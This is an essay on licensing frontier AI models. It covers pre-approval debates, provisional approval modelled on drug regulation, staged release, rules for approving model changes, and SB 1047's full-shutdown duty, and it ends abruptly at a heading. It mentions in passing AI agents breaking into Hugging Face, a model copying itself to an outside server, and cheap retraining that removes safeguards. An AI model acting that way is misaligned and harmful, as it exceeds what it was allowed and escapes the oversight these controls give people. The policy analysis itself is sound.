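On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested. Almost any chatbot could fit that description, and the ministry set no test for models to pass and no deadline for its own answer. Founders and investors protested, and a minister explained that the advisory was for large platforms, not start-ups. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that kept the request to label unreliable models but dropped the need for permission.

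The advisory showed how vulnerable a permission rule is when officials can't tell a company what to submit or when to expect an answer. It didn't last long enough for anyone to judge how such a rule affects safety or innovation.

### Does prior approval slow innovation for nothing?

Daniel Castro argues against requiring approval in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He writes that companies develop models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. He argues that American companies would bear the delay and the cost while foreign developers kept releasing models, including open-weight ones that anyone can download, so attackers would get similar capabilities anyway. He adds that much of the danger comes from insecure software that criminals already exploit without advanced AI, and he would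 rather fund fixes for it and voluntary testing by CAISI.

Castro's example shows how slow a federal review can be, but an AI review would not have to take as long. Under the decision rule, if a model's benefits are worth $2 billion a year, a one-month review costs about $167 million in lost benefits, so it is worthwhile if it prevents a trillion-dollar disaster once in every 6,000 releases. A five-year review would cost $10 billion and would have to prevent such a disaster once in every 100 releases. Castro is right that an aviation-style timetable would be very hard to justify for AI, and the model would be obsolete before the review ended. A one-month review is much easier to defend, provided the agency has the staff to finish it and the examiners can find the danger.

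The argument about foreign models depends on how capable those models are. Where a foreign open-weight model can do the same damage, an American refusal prevents little, so the regulator should lower L. Where the American model is ahead, even a few months' delay could let defenders use it to repair their systems first, as Anthropic's Glasswing partners set out to do. A gate could also cover foreign companies' hosted services in the United States, though not weights that someone downloads from abroad. Castro doesn't estimate how often foreign developers already match a model that a regulator would refuse, and supporters of a gate haven't estimated how many disasters it would prevent, so both sides are arguing from analogy.

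Turner Loesel (2026) argues in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that China's registration system began as a light requirement and became licensing when regulators withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. He warns that an American government able to hold up a company's revenue might likewise start by asking for protection against cyberattacks and later ask why a model's answers contradict federal policy.

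Publishing the criteria wouldn't prevent this on its own, since China publishes its pass marks and they include political requirements. A statute could limit the grounds for refusal to a short list of catastrophic harms, so that a company could go to court if officials refused its model because of its opinions. But officials with a political motive could also do nothing and blame their workload, which is the best argument for treating silence as consent. A right to a court-ordered decision would solve much of this problem without putting an unexamined model on the market, as long as the court acted within weeks.

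## Conditional and provisional approval

A regulator that can't resolve its doubts about a product can approve it for fewer people, for fewer uses or for a limited time, and require the company to gather the missing evidence meanwhile. For an AI model that finds software vulnerabilities, a license might limit access to 100 security teams at hospitals and utilities, cap the requests each team can send, forbid the teams to connect the model to outside networks, and expire after 90 days unless the company has filed its incident reports. Drug regulators have granted such approvals for more than 30 years, and researchers have counted how often companies delivered the missing evidence.

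### Drugs approved on early evidence

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, after patients with serious diseases pressed for faster access to new drugs. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* lets the agency approve a drug because of its effect on a surrogate endpoint. This is an early measure, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit patients care about, such as living longer. The company usually has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards to test that prediction.

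The early evidence is often limited. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that later became permanent and found that half of the original trials had 143 patients or fewer. About two-thirds had a single arm, meaning that every patient got the drug and researchers compared the results with those of past patients. Tumours rarely shrink on their own, so such a trial can show that a drug shrinks them, but it can't reliably show that the drug helps patients live longer.

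The European Union has offered conditional authorisation for drugs since 2006. According to *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, the available data must favour the drug, the company must be likely to supply the remaining data, the drug must meet an unmet medical need, and the benefit of having it now must outweigh the risk of the missing data. The authorisation lapses after one year unless regulators renew it, and they renew it annually until the data arrive, according to *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*. An American accelerated approval has no end date, so the drug stays on the market if officials do nothing.

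*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) counted the outcomes of early approvals of cancer drugs in the United States and China. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) did the same for the European Union.

| Approvals studied | Became permanent | Still provisional | Withdrawn |
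| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 166 US cancer approvals, 1992–2022, followed to August 2024 (Tibau and colleagues) | 102 (61%) | 34 (20%) | 30 (18%) |
| 161 US cancer approvals based on single-arm trials, to August 2025 (Du and colleagues) | 71 (44%) | 67 (42%) | 23 (14%) |
| 105 Chinese cancer approvals based on single-arm trials, to August 2025 (Du and colleagues) | 25 (24%) | 78 (74%) | 2 (2%) |
| 26 EU cancer drugs, 2017–2022, followed to March 2025 (Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues) | 10 (38%) | 14 (54%) | 2 (8%) |

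The two American rows differ partly because the second includes approvals from the last few years, whose trials have had less time to finish. Even so, 18 of the second row's 67 open cases had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials. In Europe, 4 of the 14 drugs that were still provisional had passed their last listed due date, one of them by three years. Regulators may still be reviewing finished work, so a missed date doesn't show that a drug is useless.

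The 23 American drugs in the second row that lost approval did so after an average of five years on sale, 16 of them because their confirmatory trials had failed. Outside cancer, a failed trial often did not lead to withdrawal. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* found eight approved uses from 1992 to 2018 with at least one failed confirmatory trial. The FDA withdrew only one of them for that reason, more than 11 years after approving it. Three others received permanent approval because different trials succeeded.

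### Makena and the 2022 reform

Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on an early measure of benefit, on condition that the company test whether it prevented illness and death among newborns. The trial found no such effect and didn't reproduce the early result.

The FDA's drug center proposed to withdraw Makena in October 2020, and the company asked for a hearing nine days later. According to the FDA's *Final Decision on Withdrawal of MAKENA (Hydroxyprogesterone Caproate)* (2023), the agency took ten months to grant the request and another 14 to hold the hearing, which lasted three days. It withdrew the drug and its eight generic versions on April 6, 2023, two and a half years after the proposal and 12 years after approval. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, called it tragic that medicine still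 had no proven way to prevent premature birth, but the FDA held that the lack of a proven preventive treatment could not justify keeping a drug whose benefits no longer outweighed its risks.

Congress had changed the rules in late December 2022, a little over three months before the withdrawal. Some companies had not enrolled any patients in a confirmatory trial a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. In September 2022 a government inspector general reported that more than a third of drugs with accelerated approval had incomplete trials, and that 34 percent of those drugs had at least one trial running late, according to the law firm Cooley (2023).

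Under the reform, the FDA must set the conditions of any required study by the day it approves the drug, and these may include enrolment targets and a completion date. It may also require the study to be under way before approval. To withdraw a drug, it must give the company notice, an explanation, and a chance to meet and to appeal in writing. It must also take public comments, and consult outside experts if the company asks and they haven't already advised on the question. These steps don't include a public hearing like Makena's, but the reform sets no deadline for any of them. The FDA's guidance on the procedure, *Accelerated Approval* (2024), was still a draft two years after the reform.

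The requirement to start confirmatory trials early has the best evidence behind it. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs reached full approval after a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the FDA first approved them, and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Part of that gap may be due to the drugs themselves, since the study also found that the more beneficial ones finished sooner. In 2023, the first year under the reform, 10 of 11 novel drugs with accelerated approval had confirmatory studies running or finished, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* (2024). The law can't account for all of this, because it was only days old when that year began and the companies had planned many of the trials before it passed.

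### Stages for an AI model

An AI regulator can copy provisional drug approval only in part, because much of a model's risk falls on people who don't use it and an older model can usually do most of the same work. The regulator would therefore have less reason than a drug regulator to accept weak evidence, and more reason to limit how widely a model spreads while more evidence comes in.

Limits on a hosted model are also easier to enforce than limits on a drug's label. A developer can close an account, block a function or cap the number of requests, and the regulator can read the logs. *Certified Safe* proposes a deployment card with conditions of use and continuing safety duties attached. A regulator could add a stage and an end date to the card.

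Developers already release some models in stages by choice, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. These arrangements don't tell customers, or the developer's competitors, what would move a model forward or back. In a licensing system, those rules could look like this:

| Stage | Who may use the model | What opens the next stage | What sends the model back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing partners | About 100 organisations, for four weeks | Complete logs, an explanation for every serious incident, a successful drill in cutting off access, and a failed attempt by outside attackers to defeat the safeguards | A serious incident without an explanation, abilities beyond those in the application, or missing reports |
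| Vetted users | Tens of thousands of people with confirmed identities | Safeguards that hold against strangers paid to break them, and quick repair of the faults they find | A way to obtain a listed dangerous ability that the developer can't close within days |
| General access | Anyone, through the developer's own service | Tests with the safeguards removed, showing that the model gives attackers little beyond what they can already download | A newly discovered dangerous ability, or harm that the safeguards should have prevented |
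| Open weights | Anyone, on any computer | No further stage | Nothing can |

Each stage of release needs a fallback in case the model fails. A model that fails among vetted users goes back to the partners only, and one that fails among the partners goes back to the developer's own testers. If it fails in general access, the developer could move customers to an older approved model. Blocked requests to Claude Fable already go to an older model, so the switch is technically possible, though software built around the newer model may work badly with the replacement.

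Publishing a model's weights comes last because nobody can recall them afterwards. A year of safe hosted use is weak evidence that publication would be safe, because the safeguards were working all year and anyone who downloads the weights can remove those safeguards. The regulator should therefore treat publication as a separate application and require the full standard of proof. This would be hard on developers who publish weights on principle, since they would first have to run a hosted service or pay someone else to run one.

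### What a four-week preview can show

Suppose that 100 partners use a model for four weeks, or 400 partner-weeks in total, and report no serious incidents. By the rule of three, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious incidents is at most 3 in 400, or 0.75 percent, per partner-week.

At a rate of 0.75 percent per partner-week, a partner who kept using the model would have about one chance in three of a serious incident within a year. If the true incident rate per partner-week is r, the chance that the preview reveals at least one incident is 1 − (1 − r)^400. The preview is therefore good at catching frequent faults but very unlikely to catch rare ones, which matter more once the public has the model.

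| True rate of incidents | Chance that the preview reveals at least one | Expected incidents per week among a million users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 per week | 98 percent | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33 percent | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 percent | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.04 percent | 1 |

The last column assumes that each member of the public is as likely to have an incident as a whole partner organisation. If each partner had 500 employees using the model independently, the preview would provide 200,000 employee-weeks, and the limit would fall to 0.0015 percent per employee. But colleagues tend to use the same software for the same tasks, so the evidence supports a limit somewhere between the two figures.

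The limit rises to 3 percent if a partner that has no incidents in the first week will also have none in the next three, because the preview then contains only 100 independent observations. If partners notice only half of the incidents, the original limit doubles to 1.5 percent. The calculation also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, so that evidence has to come from paid attackers.

Extending the preview lowers the limit slowly. Eight weeks instead of four would halve it to about 0.4 percent, and reaching one in a million with the same 100 partners would take 30,000 weeks. Adding users lowers it faster. With 50,000 vetted users for four weeks, the limit would be 0.0015 percent per user-week, about one in 67,000, which is a good reason to have the middle stage. Millions of users would still encounter faults that nobody had seen, so the developer would have to keep reporting incidents after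 general release, as drug companies do with side effects.

A preview without incidents is also a kind of surrogate endpoint. In 2016, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) accepted lower levels of two markers of liver damage as evidence for Ocaliva, a drug for a rare liver disease. EMA's *Ocaliva* reports that in a later trial, patients on the drug died, needed a transplant or suffered liver failure about as often as those on a placebo. A model's refusal rate in tests could likewise look excellent without predicting how much harm the model does in use.

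### When the permission runs out

An expiry date matters only if officials are willing to let the permission end. European regulators have to renew a conditional authorisation every year, yet one of the drugs that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues studied had held one for almost six years. Regulators find it easier to renew an authorisation than to refuse, because patients already take the drug. The company also has less reason to hurry a trial that could end its sales.

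American administrative law can weaken expiry dates further. If the holder of a federal license for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time, the license generally stays in force until the agency decides, so an understaffed AI regulator could let a provisional model run indefinitely. A better rule would depend on who was late. If the company failed to file its evidence, the model would drop back a stage on the expiry date. If the company filed on time but the regulator was slow, the model would keep its current users for one fixed extension but could not add any. Neither side would then gain by waiting. As with drugs, the outside attackers and monitoring should be in place before a stage opens, so that the company can't use the first weeks to arrange them.

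Withdrawing a product disrupts the customers who depend on it. Four cancer drugs whose confirmatory trials failed accounted for $14 billion of federal health spending through 2020, according to *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, though some of that probably paid for other approved uses. When the European Commission revoked Ocaliva's authorisation, the company could still supply existing patients through special programs. Business customers also come to depend on AI models, as Legion LegalTech argued in its lawsuit over the June shutdown of Claude Fable. A license could require developers to keep an older approved model running and bar provisional models from emergency services and similar systems. It could also give customers 30 days' warning when a permission ends because of missing paperwork, but not when the model has turned out to be dangerous.

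Politics and litigation add to the delay. The European Commission revoked Ocaliva's authorisation on August 30, 2024. A court suspended the revocation five days later, and it took effect again only after 12 weeks. An AI regulator that withdrew a popular chatbot would face the developer's lawyers and millions of annoyed users, including some legislators. Withdrawing the model would be far easier while only 100 partners had it. This is a reason to put the hardest tests before general access, even though a longer preview keeps useful models from the public.

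Early access gives partners an advantage over their competitors. A bank with four weeks' access to a model that finds security flaws can repair its systems before its rivals can, and a software firm can build a product on the model before competitors see it. Officials could also favour their friends when choosing partners. Some places should go to organisations with the most to defend, such as hospitals and power companies. For the rest, the regulator could publish the entry requirements and draw lots among the applicants who meet them. Drawing lots would also make the partners more representative of ordinary business users.

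## Approving changes to a model already approved

Examiners approve the version of a model that they tested, but the developer may change it a week later by retraining it, giving it new tools, putting different software around it, or letting it use more computing for each answer. Even a change that leaves the weights alone can matter. If a model succeeds at a hacking task once in 20 attempts, software that lets it make ten independent attempts raises its chance of succeeding at least once to about 40 percent.

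A regulator can't review every change as if it were a new model. If five developers each updated a model every week, they would file 260 applications a year. A team of ten examiners that takes 30 days over each review can finish about 12 a year, so the regulator would need roughly 220 examiners, about seven times as many people as CAISI employed in July. But if the regulator ignored changes, a developer could win approval for a weak version and strengthen it afterwards. Reactor regulators, medical device regulators and the European Commission have each set rules for deciding which changes matter.

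### Eight questions for a reactor operator

American reactor operators can alter a plant without asking the NRC first, within limits set by a regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the government's online text of the rule, an operator must work out whether the change would:

1. make an accident that the plant's safety report analyses more than minimally more frequent;
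2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make possible a type of accident that the report doesn't cover;
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal cladding around the fuel;
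8. depart from the method of evaluation behind the report's safety analyses.

If every answer is no and the change doesn't affect the technical specifications (operating limits written into the license), the operator may go ahead. If any answer is yes, the operator must get a license amendment first. An operator could probably replace a worn pump with an equivalent one without an amendment. But if the new pump and its backup ran the same software, one bug could stop both, and the operator would have to answer yes to the sixth question unless the report already covered that failure.

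The words "more than minimal" date from a 1999 revision. The old test, described in the Federal Register (1999), was whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question". Read literally, it covered any change that might make an accident even slightly more likely. The NRC proposed loosening the rule again in July 2026. Under the proposal, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase was minimal, and could change some evaluation methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable program for validating them.

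### Changes approved in advance

The FDA regulates medical devices, many of which now contain AI, such as software that looks for a collapsed lung on an X-ray. Manufacturers want to retrain this software as they collect more scans. Since December 2022, the law has let them use a predetermined change control plan to seek approval of future changes along with the device itself.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan. The company lists the specific changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one and what results each must achieve, and assesses the benefits and risks. For the X-ray software, a plan might let the company release a version retrained on images from new brands of scanner, provided it still found at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs in scans from hospitals that had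 supplied no training data.

A company that changes its device according to its plan records the change and doesn't need to apply again. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application, as does almost any change to the plan. If the company departs from the plan without permission, the FDA can treat the device as illegal to sell and seek to seize it. The agency replaced its earlier guidance in August 2025 with a version that includes a flowchart for deciding when to apply again, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

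The FDA wants each plan to cover a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). That is practical for software with one task and a measurable right answer. But the developer of a general-purpose model would struggle to list next year's changes, and no single score would show that the changed model was still safe.

### One third of the original computing

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on a model's "provider", so the European Commission had to decide when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider too. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding, set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model. The Commission chose a fraction because teaching new material to a large model takes more computing than teaching the same material to a small one. It acknowledges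 that few modifications now reach the threshold. California's SB 1047 would instead have used a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million.

The fraction applies only when someone other than the original developer changes the model. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the main training run as work on the same model, including compression, merging with other models and any amount of further training. The developer must keep assessing the model's risks throughout.

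The imaginary company in the thresholds discussion trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $90 million. An outsider modifying the model would become a provider after using about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $30 million at the same price. The guidelines accept estimates that are off by up to 30 percent, so an outsider who honestly reported 2.5 × 10^25 might actually have used 3.2 × 10^25.

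An outsider who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a third of the Act's threshold for systemic risk, or 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is an eighth of the real limit for this model, so an outsider could become a provider by making a change that would not make a better-informed outsider one.

### Five changes under three rules

Suppose the imaginary company has a license for a hosted model that writes code and answers questions. Its safety case relies on filters that block requests for help with hacking. To apply the reactor questions, a regulator would have to replace "accident" with a listed harm, such as an attack on a hospital network, and "equipment important to safety" with the filters and monitoring. The company has a change plan that covers compression and further training, as long as the model's score on a hacking test stays below a set limit. The one-third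 rule never applies to the developer, so the column for that rule below assumes that an outside firm made the same change.

| Change | Reactor-style questions | Plan approved in advance | One-third rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patched safety filter | Go ahead, with a written evaluation | Apply, because the plan left out filters | Not a new provider |
| New round of reinforcement learning on coding, 4 × 10^24 operations | Probably apply | Go ahead if the hacking score stays below the limit | Not a new provider, at 5 percent of the original computing |
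| Added control of a computer | Apply | Apply | Not a new provider |
| Compressed copy | Go ahead if the copy passes the original tests | Go ahead if it passes | Not a new provider |
| Ten times more computing per answer | Apply | Apply, because the plan left it out | Not a new provider |

The filter patch blocks a trick that attackers have been using. Under the reactor questions, the company needs to show only that the patch opens no new gaps. Under the FDA's approach, a good patch can require an application because it significantly affects safety, even though the effect is an improvement. The company would have to wait for approval because the plan did not cover filters.

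The approaches disagree most about the coding round. A model that gets better at finding bugs in its own code will probably get better at finding them in other people's, so under the reactor questions the company would probably have to apply for approval. Under the plan, the company can proceed because the regulator has already approved the test. Whether that is safe depends on the test, which can become less informative if the company trains the model on similar exercises. The one-third rule doesn't cover a single round, but seven such rounds would use 35 percent as much computing as the original training, so a rule of this kind should state whether rounds are counted together. An outsider who had to use the fallback figure would become a provider after a single round.

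A model with computer control can click, type and run programs. Adding this ability may take no training, in which case there is again nothing to measure under the one-third rule. But the model could now delete files or send messages, so the company must answer yes to the fifth question. Computer control would also be a new use that the regulator never considered.

Compression stores each weight with fewer digits. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits, so the compressed copy is cheaper to run and easier to steal. It usually behaves much like the original, but rounding the weights could affect which requests it refuses. A company that relied on the original's test results without testing the copy would be departing from the approved method of evaluation, the subject of the eighth question.

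The increase in computing per answer also leaves the weights unchanged. If the license limited computing per answer, as technical specifications set limits for a reactor, the company would need an amendment to raise the limit, however it answered the eight questions.

An informed outsider could make any of the five changes without becoming a new provider under the Commission's rule, but would become one by spending $35 million on training the model to write better Finnish. The rule decides who has legal duties and was not meant to decide which changes need approval. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an earlier paper whose title is a good summary of the problem with using compute alone, *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved without Expensive Retraining*. A compute fraction would still be useful as a backstop, because it is hard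 to dispute whether a large training run took place.

I would use the reactor questions as the general rule and approved plans for the few changes that developers make every week. The questions can catch a change that nobody foresaw, but they depend heavily on honest answers.

### Who classifies a change, and who checks

Under both American rules, the company decides whether its own change needs approval, and it has an obvious incentive to decide that approval isn't needed. Boeing's 2016 redesign of its MCAS flight software shows the danger when a regulator doesn't learn that a change has altered the original safety analysis.

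An AI regulator could limit a company's discretion by listing changes that always need approval, such as giving a model control of outside systems. Company staff who don't answer to the product team could classify the rest and sign their decisions. In doubtful cases, the company should be able to get a ruling from the regulator within days. The FDA already encourages manufacturers to ask its reviewers whether a change fits the plan.

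When reactor operators change a plant without NRC approval, they must write down why the change didn't need it. They must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) gives inspectors criteria for judging whether a change needed approval. A model that changes weekly could go through 104 versions between reports, so an AI developer should log each change when it happens.

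If five of those 104 changes needed approval and didn't get it, an inspector who examined 20 at random would have about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of them. With just one such change, the chance would be only about one in five. Inspectors should therefore check changes to tools, computing limits and filters first, then sample randomly from the rest.

The developer would also have to keep a copy of every version it deployed, so that inspectors could repeat the tests. Inspectors could find unlogged changes by comparing the running model's digital fingerprint with the latest one in the log. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's files. It would have to cover filters, tools and settings as well as weights, or it would miss three of the five changes.

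Small changes can also add up. Reactor operators compare each change with a safety report that already includes their earlier changes. If an AI developer could raise a risk by 10 percent with each change without applying for approval, ten changes would multiply the risk by 2.6. The FDA has a better rule for new devices. A manufacturer that compares a new device with an existing one changed under a plan must use the version from before those changes. An AI regulator could require developers to compare every change with the version the regulator last examined.

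### Changes by other companies

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI examine downstream developers, who modify models that others built. For example, a hospital software firm might train an existing model on medical notes. Such firms can increase risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, sometimes without meaning to. They may know too little about the original model to test for these risks, and the original developer can't predict everything they will do.

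The paper compares three ways to handle firms that modify another developer's model: regulating them directly, making the original developer limit what they can do, and relying on guidance and ordinary liability law. It expects rules for the original developer to be necessary. Licensing every modifier would be impractical because there are so many worldwide, and the paper proposes regulating them directly only where they could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. It also warns that original developers might become too restrictive.

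Its approach works best when customers retrain a model on the developer's own machines. The developer can screen the training data, test the result and refuse to run it, so the license could make the developer responsible for customised versions. But a customer can still connect the model to software the developer never sees. A developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control, and removing the model's safety training costs far less than $30 million. The regulator can reliably limit such changes only before the weights are published.

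### Letting safety fixes through

A strict rule on changes can delay the repair of a dangerous fault. If attackers exploit a gap in a filter 50 times a day, a 30-day review of the patch allows 1,500 more successful attacks. Developers might also put off looking for faults if every repair required another application.

Other regulators allow some urgent safety changes without prior approval. Reactor operators may depart from a license condition in an emergency if they must do so at once to protect the public. Drug companies can add a stronger warning to a label as soon as they file the change with the FDA. An AI license could similarly let a developer immediately block more requests, remove a tool, lower a computing limit or return to an earlier approved version, as long as it told the regulator within a day.

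The exception for emergency patches should cover only changes that restrict the model. Retraining a model to refuse more requests changes its weights and could alter other behaviour, so the company should restrict access first and then apply to release the retrained version. MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX software that contributed to two fatal crashes, was also meant to correct a handling problem. Even a filter can do harm if it blocks security teams that rely on the model to find flaws in their own systems, so the regulator should review emergency patches afterwards and be able to order changes.

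## SB 1047's full-shutdown requirement and later kill-switch bills

An emergency restriction on a model works only if the developer has built the means to carry it out. In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, members of Congress proposed similar "kill switch" requirements.

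### What SB 1047 required

California's SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if that computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It would also have applied to a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the compute figures every year.

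Many of the duties extended to "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed without fine-tuning, for example by adding tools. They also included copies fine-tuned below the threshold, but the final text listed only those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Read literally, this left out a copy retrained for $50,000, although light retraining is a cheap way to remove a model's safeguards. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might have treated such a copy as the covered model itself.

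Before starting to train a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined a full shutdown as ending the operation of:

1. the training of a covered model;
2. a covered model controlled by the developer;
3. all covered model derivatives controlled by the developer.

The developer could keep the weights, since the definition required it to stop running the model but not to delete it.

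The bill left the decision to shut down a model with the developer, but required it to describe in its protocol when it would do so and to follow the protocol as written. A company that promised to shut down a model if it copied itself to an outside server, then kept it running after that happened, would have broken the law. A company could avoid such violations by writing narrow conditions. No state official could order a shutdown, though the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

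The bill required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or water system. It didn't require the developer to provide a replacement, so an electricity company that used the model to balance supply and demand would have needed its own backup.

SB 1047 did not require government approval to release a model. The developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable, but it made that judgment itself. It then had up to 30 days after the first release or other use to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive. It also had to undergo an independent audit every year from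 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The ban on unreasonable risk would also have covered internal use, except for training and evaluating the model. In that respect, the bill went further than any state law passed since.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. But these penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that trained a model with no way to shut it down would probably have faced an injunction instead of a fine.

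SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off the machines those customers were using. This applied to clusters with a maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations a second, or 100,000 chips like those in the earlier example. A cluster of 90,000 such chips would have been exempt, yet it could have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations in about 32 days at 40 percent of its maximum speed.

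### The state agency in earlier drafts

The bill's earlier versions gave the state more work, though none included an approval gate. An early 2024 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a broader definition of a covered model, which included models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. Before training, a developer would determine whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one. A developer that made this "positive safety determination" was exempt from most other duties, including the duty to be able to shut the model down.

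Developers would have submitted yearly certifications, signed under penalty of perjury, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would have reviewed them, published summaries and charged fees. It could have issued guidance, but it could not have refused permission to train or release a model.

Legislators then softened the standard by replacing the safety determination with a "limited duty exemption", according to bill text tracked by LegiPlex, a legislative database. The exemption required a developer only to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. That June, a California Assembly committee proposed dropping the exemption and moving the division under a new Board of Frontier Models. In August, legislators removed the division from the bill and had companies send their statements to the attorney general instead.

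The final bill kept the board, whose nine members would have included experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, one person from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. The board would have approved the state's regulations on thresholds and audits, but companies would not have applied to it for approval.

### The fight over open models

The shutdown requirement became one of the most disputed parts of the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that the requirement would badly damage open-source AI, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its maker might delete. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, objected that the bill would make developers responsible for what other people did with a published model.

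Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that a developer had to shut down only the copies under its own control. The final definition supports him. If a company published a model's weights and a university downloaded them, the company would have had neither the duty nor the means to shut down the university's copy. Li's fear of deletion was mistaken, at least about the version that passed.

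Meta's objection was stronger. Before publishing a model, a developer had to judge whether it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer of a hosted model could argue that it would notice misuse and switch the model off, but a developer that published weights could not, so the same model might have been legal to host and illegal to publish. Supporters could defend that result because publication is more dangerous, but they couldn't say that the bill had no effect on open weights. The bill did reduce the burden by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

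A shutdown would not reach the copies most likely to have lost their safeguards, so safety advocates could also object to this limit. But no California law could have made a developer switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The bill's best protection against harm from open weights was its requirement that developers assess the risk before publishing them.

Critics also called the bill vague. It didn't define "promptly", so a developer couldn't tell whether it had minutes or days. It also didn't define "controlled". If a cloud company ran the model under a contract with the developer, both arguably controlled that copy. State regulators could have issued guidance on both words, but the first guidance wasn't due until January 2027, a year after the first audits.

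OpenAI opposed the bill, as Gluck noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024), and argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers who developed modern machine learning, supported it. Supporters pointed out that the largest developers had already promised governments to test their models for severe risks, so the bill would mostly have made them keep those promises. That was true of testing, but the developers hadn't promised a tested ability to shut everything down.

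### The veto and SB 53

Governor Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to choosing which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, and didn't mention the shutdown requirement. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a high-risk setting, and would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

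CalChamber (2024), California's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, as Newsom argued, but that is a reason to cover other models in addition to the largest ones. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still selects models by compute.

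SB 53 left out the full-shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the compulsory audits, the duties of cloud operators and the Board of Frontier Models. A company that promises a shutdown in its SB 53 framework doesn't have to show that it could carry one out.

### What a shutdown has to reach

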